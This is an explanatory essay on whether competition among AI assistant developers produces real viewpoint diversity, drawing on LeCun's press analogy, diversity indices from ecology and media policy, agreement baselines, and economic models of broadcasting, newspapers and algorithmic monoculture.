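# Does competition among many AI models yield genuine viewpoint pluralism?

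## What is the claim that many competing models protect open debate?

Many observers hold that competition between AI companies will keep public opinion varied and open to correction. They argue that no single company can decide what a country believes as long as its rivals offer something else, just as no single newspaper can in a country that has many. These companies make AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions using a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. People ask assistants questions they once took to a newspaper, a library or a search engine, including questions on which citizens disagree. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the leading assistants.

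The best-known comparison with newspapers comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In a keynote at the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026, he argued that people need a wide range of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press" (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Six days earlier, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he had called access to diverse assistants as important as media pluralism, according to the news site Maddyness.

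LeCun's argument has two premises. The first is that every AI model is biased. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," he told the UN audience, and in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he added that every newspaper is biased too. The second is that people will soon get nearly everything they read or hear through AI assistants. If both are true, a few assistants would pass their biases on to everyone, and having many assistants with different biases would protect against that.

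The premise about bias is hard to dispute in a modest form, since developers must choose texts and standards, and any choice favors some views over others. The premise about mediation is a forecast. At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (December 2024), LeCun predicted that AI systems would "eventually" mediate people's digital diets. Eighteen months later he said this was already happening "to a large extent". He gave no figures either time. Radcliffe (2026), in *The SOJC AI Notebook*, a newsletter on AI and the media, likewise describes chatbots as fast becoming "the new gatekeepers" of information, but this too is a commentator's impression.

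LeCun does not, however, trust the present market to supply the variety he wants. In the same New York speech, he called it very dangerous for culture, political opinion and democracy if a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled the information diet. He wants a free, shared model that anyone may adapt, which he promotes through a collaborative effort named Project Tapestry. (He has a professional interest because he advises the AI Alliance, the coalition behind Tapestry, and Meta was giving away its own Llama models when he spoke to the Security Council.) LeCun therefore supports only part of the popular claim. He argues that open debate requires diverse assistants, but he doubts that competition among companies will produce them, at least while the companies are few and keep their models closed.

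### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages, and either stage can give it a viewpoint.

In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts a model on a very large collection of text so that it predicts the next word better. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that the model produces a probability for each possible next word, which is feasible because the number of words is finite. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. A well-trained model therefore mirrors the proportions in its collection. If seven in ten texts that open with a given sentence go on to favour rent control and three go on to oppose it, the best prediction is close to seventy-thirty.

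This stage produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. If a user types an instruction, the model may carry on writing as though the instruction were the start of a document. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model doing this and warns that base models indiscriminately reproduce the patterns of their training data, including misinformation and abuse. The same trait means that a base model has no settled voice of its own and can continue in the voice of a socialist or a libertarian, depending on how the text begins.

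In post-training, the developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, many of them written by experts. Next, people rank pairs or sets of the model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and use the rankings directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the technique, describes the reward model as a proxy for the true objective and the preference data as noisier than the data for instruction tuning. It also covers a newer kind of training that needs no raters because a computer can verify the answers.

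That last method suits mathematics and programming, where a proof or a program either works or fails. Questions about rent control or abortion have no such check, so training on them relies on the rankings of the chosen raters and whatever standards the developer sets. Optimisation can also amplify a mild preference. If raters favour a cautious answer slightly but consistently, a model tuned hard for reward may give that answer nearly every time, losing the base model's seventy-thirty split. Developers usually reduce this effect by limiting how far the model may drift from its starting point.

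One company's decisions then reach all of its users. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes a "constitution" that sets out objectives for its models, and says the document was written for the "mainline, general-access" ones. But developers can't foresee every question. LeCun says in the conversation with Manyika that experts can supply answers to common questions, but a long tail of others always remains. An assistant's leaning on a rare question may therefore come from its training data and from habits it learned on other topics, without anyone at the company choosing it.

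### One default answer, a newspaper and a page of links

Suppose a voter wants to know whether her city should cap rents. If she reads an editorial, she gets one opinion, but she knows whose it is and probably which way the paper leans. Rival editors can read the same editorial and print a reply. If she uses a search engine, the results might include a tenants' union, a landlords' association and an economist. A single company ranked those results, perhaps badly, but she can still see that the sources disagree and has to choose which to read.

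An AI assistant gives its user one finished answer. That answer may well present both sides more fairly than an editorial would, and the user can get the opposing case by asking for it. But someone or something has already settled which sides count and how much room each receives, and the user cannot see where that happened. Millions of other people receive answers from the same model, with the same built-in tendencies. A newspaper also gives all its readers the same text, but that text is public. An assistant's answers appear in private conversations and vary with the wording of the question, so a critic has trouble finding out what other people were told. One assistant also covers medicine, history, law and politics, for which readers used to consult separate authorities.

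The press analogy is weak in another way. Newspapers send out their own reporters, so two papers can learn different facts. Language models learn mostly from what other people have written, and two companies may collect much the same writing. Only evidence can settle whether their assistants still differ as newspapers do.

### Lock-in and pluralism

*Epistemic lock-in* is a state in which a society's beliefs or values become very hard to revise, even when they are wrong. Suppose the accepted dose of a drug is too high. Doctors ask AI assistants, which repeat the textbooks. Researchers draft new reviews with the same assistants, and those reviews become training text for the next models. A careful trial points to a lower dose, but hardly anyone who asks hears of it, even though nobody has censored anything.

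*Viewpoint pluralism* is a state in which people can find, and do encounter, several seriously different positions on contested questions. For the voter above, this means coming across a good case for rent caps and a good case against them in the ordinary course of finding out about the issue. A library that holds both cases in books nobody borrows satisfies only the first part of the definition, since people can find the positions but don't encounter them. Two assistants that differ in tone but reach the same conclusion satisfy neither part.

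Pluralism is supposed to prevent lock-in, but it is not always sufficient or necessary. A country can contain two hostile camps that both have plenty of arguments and never change their minds. A scientific field can be nearly unanimous on most questions and still correct itself quickly, because anyone with a contrary result gets a hearing.

### What has to be true

For competition among assistants to protect open debate, four things must hold together:

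1. Competition must produce several models.
2. The models must differ on contested questions.
3. Users must meet the differences.
4. The differences must be of a kind that lets people find errors and correct them.

The requirement of several models is stricter than it looks, because it is easier to make new products than new models. LeCun told the Security Council in 2024 that developers had published 85,000 models derived from a single family, Meta's Llama. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that the computing power and data needed for training had concentrated much of the innovation in a few very large corporations and select nations. Governments can also reduce the choice of models. Maddyness reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models for all foreign nationals.

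Companies compete on price, speed, coding skill and manner, and they can compete hard on all of these while their assistants give the same account of a contested question such as rent control. LeCun's remedy would give everyone a common base model and leave the variety to fine-tuning, so it works only if fine-tuning can shift a viewpoint formed during the base model's training.

If five assistants disagree and each person uses only one, each person encounters only one of the five views present in society. How much disagreement people encounter depends on how users spread across products and how many use more than one assistant (multi-homing).

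The requirement about how the models differ is the easiest to overlook. An assistant that recommends rent caps on Monday and opposes them on Tuesday, for no reason, adds variety without helping anyone think. An assistant that matches its user's politics may do worse. In Paris, LeCun looked forward to assistants that people could tailor to their own "culture, value system, political views, and interests". A market of such assistants would be highly diverse, but a person with a mistaken belief could use them for years without meeting a reason to doubt it. To discover an error, a person has to encounter a competing view and reasons for it that she can examine.

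Each condition is a matter of degree, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a thousand differing models change little if nearly everyone uses the same one.

### The sceptic's view, and a reply

Sceptics question whether competing models differ enough. Rival companies train on overlapping text, hire from the same pool of people and use the same tests, so their assistants may converge on one viewpoint. A user who consulted three of them would then wrongly believe that she had three independent checks on her answer. LeCun himself complained at VivaTech that the laboratories poach one another's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so that none can risk deviating, and he called the result a "monoculture". He was criticising research strategy, specifically Silicon Valley's conviction that ever larger language models will reach human-like intelligence, according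 to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Still, pressures that make companies copy one another's methods could plausibly make their assistants' answers alike as well.

The reply is that models may agree because they are right. Every competent assistant gives the same boiling point for water, and no one wants one to give a different answer for the sake of variety. As models improve, they should agree more on matters of fact, so a measure that counted this agreement as a loss of pluralism would penalise accuracy.

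The reply is more reassuring if the models reached their answers independently. Suppose five assistants each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time when all five agree (0.7⁵ divided by the sum of 0.7⁵ and 0.3⁵). If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70 per cent of the time, and a user cannot tell from their agreement which case applies.

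The reply that models agree because they are right also explains only some of their agreement. Whether rent caps reduce the supply of housing is a question of fact, and good models might agree on it because they get it right. How to weigh a sitting tenant's security against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat is a question of value, so agreement there needs another explanation, unless one thinks such questions have correct answers that models are good at finding. Lock-in is most dangerous where the written record is wrong, and models that learnt from that record would then agree with one another and with the experts. Agreement alone is not enough to tell which explanation applies in a given case. Questions with known answers are more informative, because when several models give the same wrong answer, they can't be agreeing because they are right.

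## How can the diversity of a set of models be measured?

Media scholars and regulators measured diversity long before AI assistants existed, and one of their distinctions applies directly to AI models. Napoli (1999), in *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, split media diversity into three components. Source diversity concerns how many independent owners and outlets produce the material, content diversity concerns how different the material is, and exposure diversity concerns what people see, hear or read. A city whose ten radio stations have ten owners but all broadcast the same agency bulletin has high source diversity and low content diversity. If the stations differ but nearly everyone listens to one of them, exposure diversity is low.

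Regulators long focused on supply and hoped that varied consumption would follow. *Exposure diversity as a new cultural policy objective in the digital age*, a book chapter, questions whether many sources lead to varied content and whether varied content leads to varied consumption. *Exposure diversity as a policy goal* (2012) points to research showing a "critical gap" between what the media supply and what people are exposed to.

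This gap was central to a US court case. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission rewrote its limits on media ownership using a "Diversity Index", which drew on data about how Americans use different media to get news. A federal appeals court sent the limits back in 2004, objecting to "an unjustified assumption that media outlets of the same type make an equal contribution" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2006). Under that assumption, a station that hardly anyone watched counted as much as the market leader. *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment* (Napoli, 2011) describes the ruling as a rebuke for neglecting each outlet's actual audience. It also notes that if consumption were measured instead, most of the available material would barely register because so few people look at it.

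For AI assistants, source diversity is the number of developers that train their own models. Content diversity is how much the models' answers to the same question differ. Exposure diversity depends on which and how many assistants people use, and what they ask. These match the first three conditions for open debate listed earlier (several models, real differences, and users who encounter those differences). The media scheme has no counterpart to the fourth condition, that the differences should help people find errors.

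### Variation within a model and between models

An assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so content diversity among assistants consists of how much one model's answers vary (within-model diversity) and how much models differ from one another.

Two assistants could each argue for rent caps in a random half of their conversations and against them in the other half. Each would have high within-model diversity, but the two would behave identically. If instead one assistant always argued for caps and the other always argued against them, neither would have any within-model diversity, and they would never agree. The pooled answers would be evenly split in both cases.

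In the second pair, a person who uses one assistant hears only one side unless she asks for the other. In the first pair, she hears each side about half the time, and opening the second assistant adds nothing she couldn't get by asking the first one again. A researcher who collects only one answer from each model can't reliably tell the two pairs apart, because the assistants in the first pair will disagree half the time by chance.

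*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measures the diversity of language models' answers at three scales borrowed from ecology: within each model, among the models' average answers, and across all the models' answers pooled together. Ecologists use these scales to compare the species within each site with those across a region.

### The effective number

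Ecologists also have a way to count sources that people use unequally. If pᵢ is the share of use that goes to model i, the effective number is:

D = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The sum of squared shares is the chance that two random queries went to the same model, and D is its inverse. With four equally used models, that chance is one in four, so D is 4. If one model has 70 per cent of the use and three have 10 per cent each, the sum is 0.52 and D is 1.92. This market is about as diverse as one with two equally used models.

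This measure belongs to a family described by Leinster and Cobbold in *Measuring diversity*, in which a parameter q sets how much weight rare species receive. In the 70-10-10-10 market, q = 0 counts the models and gives 4, q = 1 (a version based on entropy) gives 2.56, q = 2 gives the 1.92 above, and the extreme case, where only the largest share matters, gives 1.43. A claim about the effective number of models therefore means little unless it states q. Markets with different shapes can also have nearly the same effective number. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a value near two in the entropy version can come from two equal options or from one dominant option with a long tail. This is also true at q = 2, where one model with 70 per cent and thirty with 1 per cent each give 2.03.

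A more serious weakness is that the formula ignores how similar the models are. Leinster and Cobbold complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. The same can happen with models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) trained identical copies of a small language model on separate slices of text and gave each copy equal weight. Their index therefore equalled the number of copies, up to 16, however alike the copies remained. That suited an experiment that varied the number of slices, but it would be misleading as a measure of diversity in a market.

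Leinster and Cobbold's correction adds a table Z, in which Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between models i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The corrected effective number is:

D = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ, where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The term (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between model i and a model drawn at random in proportion to use. Leinster and Cobbold call it the "ordinariness" of a species. If four models are used equally and every pair is 0.8 similar, each model's ordinariness is 0.25 × 1 for itself plus 0.75 × 0.8 for the other three, or 0.85. Because all four have the same value, D is 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18. The table compares this market with two others.

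| Market | Effective number if models are wholly distinct | Effective number if every pair is 0.8 similar |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, equal use | 4 | 1.18 |
| Four models, shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent | 1.92 | 1.11 |
| A thousand models, equal use | 1,000 | 1.25 |

If every pair of models has a similarity of 0.8, D cannot exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, however many models are added. Two products that run on the same model and answer identically count as one. The 85,000 Llama derivatives that LeCun mentioned at the Security Council would therefore raise D only to the extent that their answers differ.

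Accounting for similarity can change which of two communities ranks as more diverse, as well as lower their diversity scores. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed counts of one butterfly subfamily in an Ecuadorian rainforest. When they treated all species as wholly distinct, the canopy was at least as diverse as the layer below it for every value of q. When they treated species of the same genus as half alike, the lower layer was more diverse for any q above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belonged to one genus.

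But someone has to choose the similarities. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity therefore depends on which characteristics matter to the investigator. They give the example of malaria parasites, whose strains look nearly identical across the whole genome but may differ in the small region that determines how the immune system recognises them. A researcher interested in immunity should compare only that region. Two assistants' answers about rent caps may likewise share most of their words but differ in the one sentence that gives a verdict. For open debate, the similarities in Z should reflect positions and reasons more than phrasing.

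The method can also measure diversity within a single model, with answers in place of species. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses a related measure, the Vendi score, which compares every pair of a model's many answers to one question and gives the effective number of distinct answers. The paper also calculates the score separately for correct and incorrect answers, to distinguish a model that makes many different mistakes from one that has many good approaches.

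Even a corrected D describes the public as a whole, and it can be high although each person uses only one assistant.

### Why agreement needs a baseline

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

If two students work separately on a 100-question test and each gets 95 per cent right, they should both be right on about 90 questions (0.95 × 0.95) and both wrong on fewer than one (0.05 × 0.05), for a total of 90.5 matches. If their teacher finds that they matched on 92, the extra 1.5 is not evidence of copying. Had each student scored only 50 per cent, the expected number of matches would be 50, and 92 would need explaining.

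In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) give the expected agreement between two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). They explain that this baseline may be too low when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose that 80 questions on another test are easy and 20 cover a chapter that the class never studied. Both students score 80 and match on all 100 questions, although neither has copied and the formula predicts only 68 matches. A baseline that accounts for difficulty removes this excess. Jo and colleagues find that such a baseline can also remove most of the apparent excess agreement between language models.

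Whether an analyst should remove it depends on the purpose. To detect copying, the teacher should ignore mistakes caused by the missing chapter. A third student who wants a second opinion on a question from that chapter should count them, because she gains nothing by asking both classmates. The same is true of someone who asks five assistants that share their mistakes.

Researchers usually report agreement above the baseline on a standard scale:

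corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A corrected figure of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. The figure is 0.16 on the easy test and would be 0.84 on the test where both students scored 50 per cent. Methods differ in how they calculate the expected agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) calculates it from the two models' accuracies. Accuracy can't be measured on opinion questions, so an analyst must use something else, such as how often each option comes up.

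Correcting for baseline agreement can greatly reduce the measured similarity between models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences different models and human readers select from documents. Two models' selections overlapped by 62.3 per cent, but sentence position accounted for 42 of those percentage points. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tests whether tool-using models act alike when the language of a task changes. Raw agreement of 71 to 73 per cent fell to between 15 and 18 per cent after correction. The baseline was the agreement that remained when the records were shuffled so that each was compared with a record of a different task. For a single model, it ranged from 0.314 on one set of tasks to 0.947 on another, so a baseline taken from a different test would have been unreliable.

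Baselines can be wrong. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* describes two earlier versions of its baseline that failed. Two unrelated selection methods should score zero, but one of these versions gave a score well above zero when comparing random selection with a method that took the opening of each document. Under the final version, every pair that included random selection scored within 0.006 of zero.

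Another approach is to compare the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's. This suits the worry about open debate, that assistants may offer less variety than the human sources they replace. Jo and colleagues note that the analyst must choose which people to compare against, since answers from students at one university will vary less than answers from a whole country. Human answers are also becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online respondents but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

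### Embedding similarity, exact match and survey items

Researchers use three main methods to compare models' answers. The most flexible is embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with related content have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. This method works for answers of any length, including essays and advice.

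Similarity scores can be high even when two answers disagree, because answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), whose claim that models converge on open-ended questions is now in dispute. An essay for rent caps and an essay against them might well get a high similarity score.

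In the toy case, if different ideas score 0.7 anyway, one can treat 0.7 as the zero point and rescale 0.8 to (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or one third. The effective number of the four models then rises from 1.18 to 2. But Schaeffer and colleagues measured their floor on models' answers. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, the floor includes that style, and the rescaled figure leaves it out.

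Embedding measures can also count worthless variation as diversity. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), 245 of 253 pairs of models gave answers more alike than those of human respondents. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models whose non-English answers had broken down into incoherent strings. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking models to write as a poet nearly tripled one embedding measure of the pool's diversity. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which they estimated by having a language model read the answers, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance.

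Exact match is simpler. The researcher asks questions with short answers, often multiple choice, and counts how often two models give the same one. Anyone can check the count, and the agreement expected by chance is easy to calculate. Two random guessers agree half the time on yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time when there are four options, so *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) sets a separate chance level for each kind of test before comparing results. Identical free-form answers may also mean little because, as Schaeffer and colleagues observe, people asked to complete "as busy as a" will often give the same word too. Exact match also does not capture the reasons for an answer. One assistant may reject rent caps because they discourage building, and another because it prefers public housing. Both answer "no" and are counted as agreeing, though their positions would lead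 a city to very different policies.

Survey items are fixed-option questions from opinion polls that researchers put to models. They cover questions of value that have no correct answer, and the original poll provides human answers for comparison. But people rarely give an assistant a questionnaire. A model that would normally set out both sides must pick one option, and its choice may change with the wording or the order of the options. Researchers therefore need to repeat each item in several forms, or they may mistake one model's inconsistency for a difference between models. Averaging the answers can also mislead, because a model that favours rent caps and opposes higher taxes may get the same left-right score as a model with the opposite views.

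## Should competition be expected to produce different viewpoints?

Economic models predict that rivals will copy one another in some conditions and differentiate themselves in others, depending on how many rivals there are, what their customers want and how they earn their money. Economists developed these models for radio stations and newspapers, and computer scientists have since built similar ones for algorithms.

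### Radio stations and shops on a street

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of radio broadcasting. Suppose 72 per cent of listeners want one kind of programme, X, and 28 per cent want another, Y. Listeners tune in only for the kind they want, stations that offer the same kind split its audience equally, and every station wants the largest audience it can get. Two rival stations will both offer X, because each then gets 36 per cent of listeners and would get only 28 per cent by switching to Y. A third station would get 24 per cent by offering X and 28 per cent by offering Y, so it offers Y.

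If one company owned both of the first two stations, it would reach 72 per cent of listeners by broadcasting X on both, and all of them by broadcasting X on one and Y on the other. The monopolist would therefore serve the minority that two competitors would ignore.

The same arithmetic applies to a minority of any size. If a share m of the audience wants Y and n stations all offer X, each has (1 − m)/n of the audience, so a station gains audience by switching to Y only when n is greater than (1 − m)/m. It therefore takes three stations before one serves a minority of 28 per cent, and twenty before one serves a minority of 5 per cent.

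Steiner's result relies on listeners who would rather switch off than accept their second choice. If Y's fans will settle for X when they can't get Y, stations have less reason to broadcast Y.

| Number of rival stations | Audience of each if all offer X (%) | The same, if Y's fans settle for X (%) | Audience of the first station to switch to Y (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 50 | 28 |
| 3 | 24 | 33 | 28 |
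| 4 | 18 | 25 | 28 |

Y now goes on air only once there is a fourth station. The monopolist's advantage also disappears, because one channel of X already reaches the whole audience and a channel of Y would add nobody.

Harold Hotelling reached a related conclusion in 1929. Suppose residents live at even intervals along a street and walk to the nearer of two shops, which charge the same price. Each shop can win customers by moving towards its rival, so both end up side by side in the middle. The residents would walk less if the shops stood a quarter of the way in from each end. But if the shops can set their own prices, they may prefer to keep apart, because side by side they can compete only on price. Results of this kind are sensitive to the model's details. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) point out in *The Market for News* that when the cost of travel rises in proportion to distance, the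 model with prices has no stable outcome.

### Newspapers and the beliefs of their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer built a model of this type for newspapers, with a reader's beliefs in place of her address. A newspaper receives some data d, adds a slant s, and prints the news n = d + s. A newspaper can slant the news without lying. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. One newspaper warns of a recession, quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the starting rate. Another predicts a turnaround, quotes an optimist and leaves out the level.

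A reader who holds the belief b and pays a price P gets this much satisfaction from a paper:

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value to a reader of reading any newspaper, χ measures her dislike of slanted news, and φ measures her dislike of news that contradicts her beliefs. If φ is zero, readers want only information. Newspapers then report the data without slant whether there is one newspaper or two, and competition only lowers the price.

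If φ is above zero and all readers share the same belief, the slant that pleases them most is:

s = (b − d) × φ / (χ + φ)

Suppose readers think the economy is growing by 3 per cent, but the data show 1 per cent. Their satisfaction falls by the square of the gap between the news and the data, plus the square of the gap between the news and their belief. A monopolist prints news that suggests 2 per cent, which lowers satisfaction by 2 units. Two competing papers do the same, because a rival that printed 1 per cent would lower its readers' satisfaction by 4 units and lose them to the slanted paper. Competition lowers the price of the news in this example but does not make it more accurate.

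In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, when readers disagree, as they do about presidents, two competing newspapers divide the readers between them. The newspapers move towards opposite extremes because similar papers must compete on price, and each becomes more slanted than a single newspaper would be. The biases tend to cancel out for a "conscientious reader" who reads both. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

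Some evidence suggests that newspapers follow their readers. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro counted how often US dailies used phrases that partisan politicians favour, such as "personal accounts" for the privatisation of social security. They compared the result with campaign contributions in the zip codes each paper served. Shapiro said that papers appeared to be matching their slant to their customers' demand, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006). Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson later studied American newspapers of the early twentieth century. They estimated that competition had increased the political diversity of the press, though the market still supplied less diversity than would have been best.

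Gentzkow and Shapiro also modelled one way competition can reduce bias. In their 2006 model, readers want accurate news but cannot tell directly which newspapers are good. Suppose readers think there is an 80 per cent chance that a policy worked. They would expect a newspaper that always knew the truth to report success 80 per cent of the time, but an honest newspaper that is right 85 per cent of the time to report it only 71 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15). Readers therefore take a report of failure as a sign of a weaker newspaper, so a newspaper that cares about its reputation is tempted to report success even when its own evidence points to failure.

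Newspapers are less tempted to misreport if readers later learn the truth, since a newspaper that misreported then looks worse than one that told them something unwelcome. Rivals make this discovery more likely. Competition therefore reduces bias in this model only if the truth comes out and readers hear of it and hold the misreporting against the newspaper. In the Mullainathan and Shleifer model, competition does not reduce bias, because readers enjoy the slant for its own sake.

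Bias can also come from an owner or editor who wants to hide a story. Competition corrects this kind of bias more reliably, because readers who want the story will buy it from a rival. Competition among AI companies likewise protects against a company that tries to suppress a fact, provided at least one competitor has the fact and no reason to hide it.

### Many decision-makers and one algorithm

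Unlike newspapers, which write their own copy, the people and firms in the recent theory take their judgments from a shared machine. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm gets a ranking of the candidates either from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

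The paper proves that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose, whatever the other does, and that leaves both worse off than if they had kept their recruiters. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. Adopting it then gains the firm nothing. But the rival now picks more accurately, so when the firm hires second, it chooses from weaker candidates than if both had used recruiters. The proof requires that when two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still better on average than the second name on the same list. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's list is less accurate.

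The loss seems to be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds it for a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report that when firms can choose between shared and independent methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

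Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against several complaints. Critics often argue that a shared algorithm locks the same unlucky people out of every job, but they reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is the same however firms choose. They take more seriously the complaint that a single algorithm wastes information that several independent judges would have, though separate algorithms trained on overlapping data will share mistakes. A single system could also combine all the judges' scores. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a system that averaged every firm's estimates hired slightly better people than the separate firms did, and both beat an ordinary shared algorithm. They doubt that anyone could build such a system in practice, because its maker would have to repeat every judge's work.

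The objection they find most compelling concerns exploration, and it bears directly on lock-in. Suppose an old dose of a drug cures 70 per cent of patients and a new dose cures 80 per cent, but the old dose happens to do better in the first small trials. Each doctor wants the best for her patient, so she prescribes the dose with the better record. If all doctors consult one shared record, they will probably keep prescribing the old dose, and the new one will never get the further trials that would show it is better. If several groups of doctors keep separate records, one group may have a run of bad luck with the old dose, switch to the new one, and discover that it is better.

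Hedden and Raghavan prove that, with two options, enough patients and people who always pick what looks best, a single shared record is more likely than several separate ones to leave society wrong about which option is better. In simulations with 1,000 successive choices, the failure rate fell as the number of separate records rose. They also note that the argument is weaker if a platform experiments deliberately, as Google and Netflix do, or if some people ignore the recommendations or like taking risks, since even a few such people may explore enough for everyone.

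Beliefs and treatments fit this argument better than jobs do. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, so firms that share a list still have to work their way down it. Any number of people can adopt the same belief, so no one has to take the second-best one. But the proof is about the number of separate records, not separate companies. If five laboratories train their models on the same published trials, their assistants behave more like one group of doctors than like five.

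### Competition among people who use generative AI

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) reaches a more optimistic result. It studies producers who use AI tools to make content that competes for attention, such as advertisements or illustrations. Each producer chooses a type of content, and type k is worth dₖ to a producer who is alone in making it. If C producers make the same type, each receives dₖ divided by s(C), a penalty that increases with C. Producers who use the same tool can make its output more or less varied, but they cannot change how the tool ranks answers.

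Raghavan's simplest example has two producers and two types, worth 3 and 2, and producers who choose the same type split its value equally. A producer with no competitor would always make the first type. With two, each makes it with probability p, and p settles where both types pay equally:

3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2), which gives p = 4/5

So competition moves a fifth of the output to the second type, while the best arrangement for everyone would move two fifths. Raghavan proves more generally that output becomes more diverse with more producers or a heavier penalty for similarity, but remains less diverse than would be best for everyone.

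When producers can also choose their tool, the model that performs best alone may not win. Raghavan tested this with six small language models on Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish that begins with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. He mostly used a milder rule under which players who match share the point. Playing alone, a Llama model gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time and a Phi model 68 per cent. With more players Phi did better, because it had many different valid answers while Llama's less obvious answers were often wrong. In every pairing of the six models, both kept some users once there were enough players. Raghavan concludes that a developer may do well with a model that fills a gap its rivals have left, even if it is not the best model for everyone. He calls this "competitive alignment".

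The result depends on the penalty for similarity. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have no reason to avoid setting the same problems as each other until solutions circulate online. Similarly, a person who asks an assistant whether rent caps work loses nothing if her neighbour gets the same answer, and would probably be reassured. In Raghavan's model, users who face no penalty all take the tool's top-ranked answer. A columnist who needs something fresh to say about rent caps does face a penalty. On this argument, diversity is an advantage in the market for commentary but not in the much more common case of people who only want to know the answer.

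### Which assumptions hold for assistants?

The fixed cost of training a leading model is so high that only a few companies can afford it, which puts the market at the top of Steiner's table. Suppose each percentage point of the audience is worth one unit of money and a station costs 30 units to run. Two stations that offer X earn 36 each and survive. A third would earn 24 from X or 28 from Y, so it never opens, and 28 per cent of the public goes unserved even though anyone is free to enter. AI companies may be losing money for years in the hope of later profit, which would temporarily let more of them into the market than this calculation allows.

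A radio station has to choose one programme for everyone, but an assistant can give each user a different answer. A single AI company is therefore more like Steiner's monopolist with unlimited channels, which is encouraging for the supply of viewpoints. However, if the company gives every user the view she already holds, it recreates Mullainathan and Shleifer's divided readership within one product. An assistant can also set out both sides of an argument in one answer, which Steiner's stations could not do. If all the companies do this in the same way, their answers will be balanced but nearly identical, and they will all leave out the same positions.

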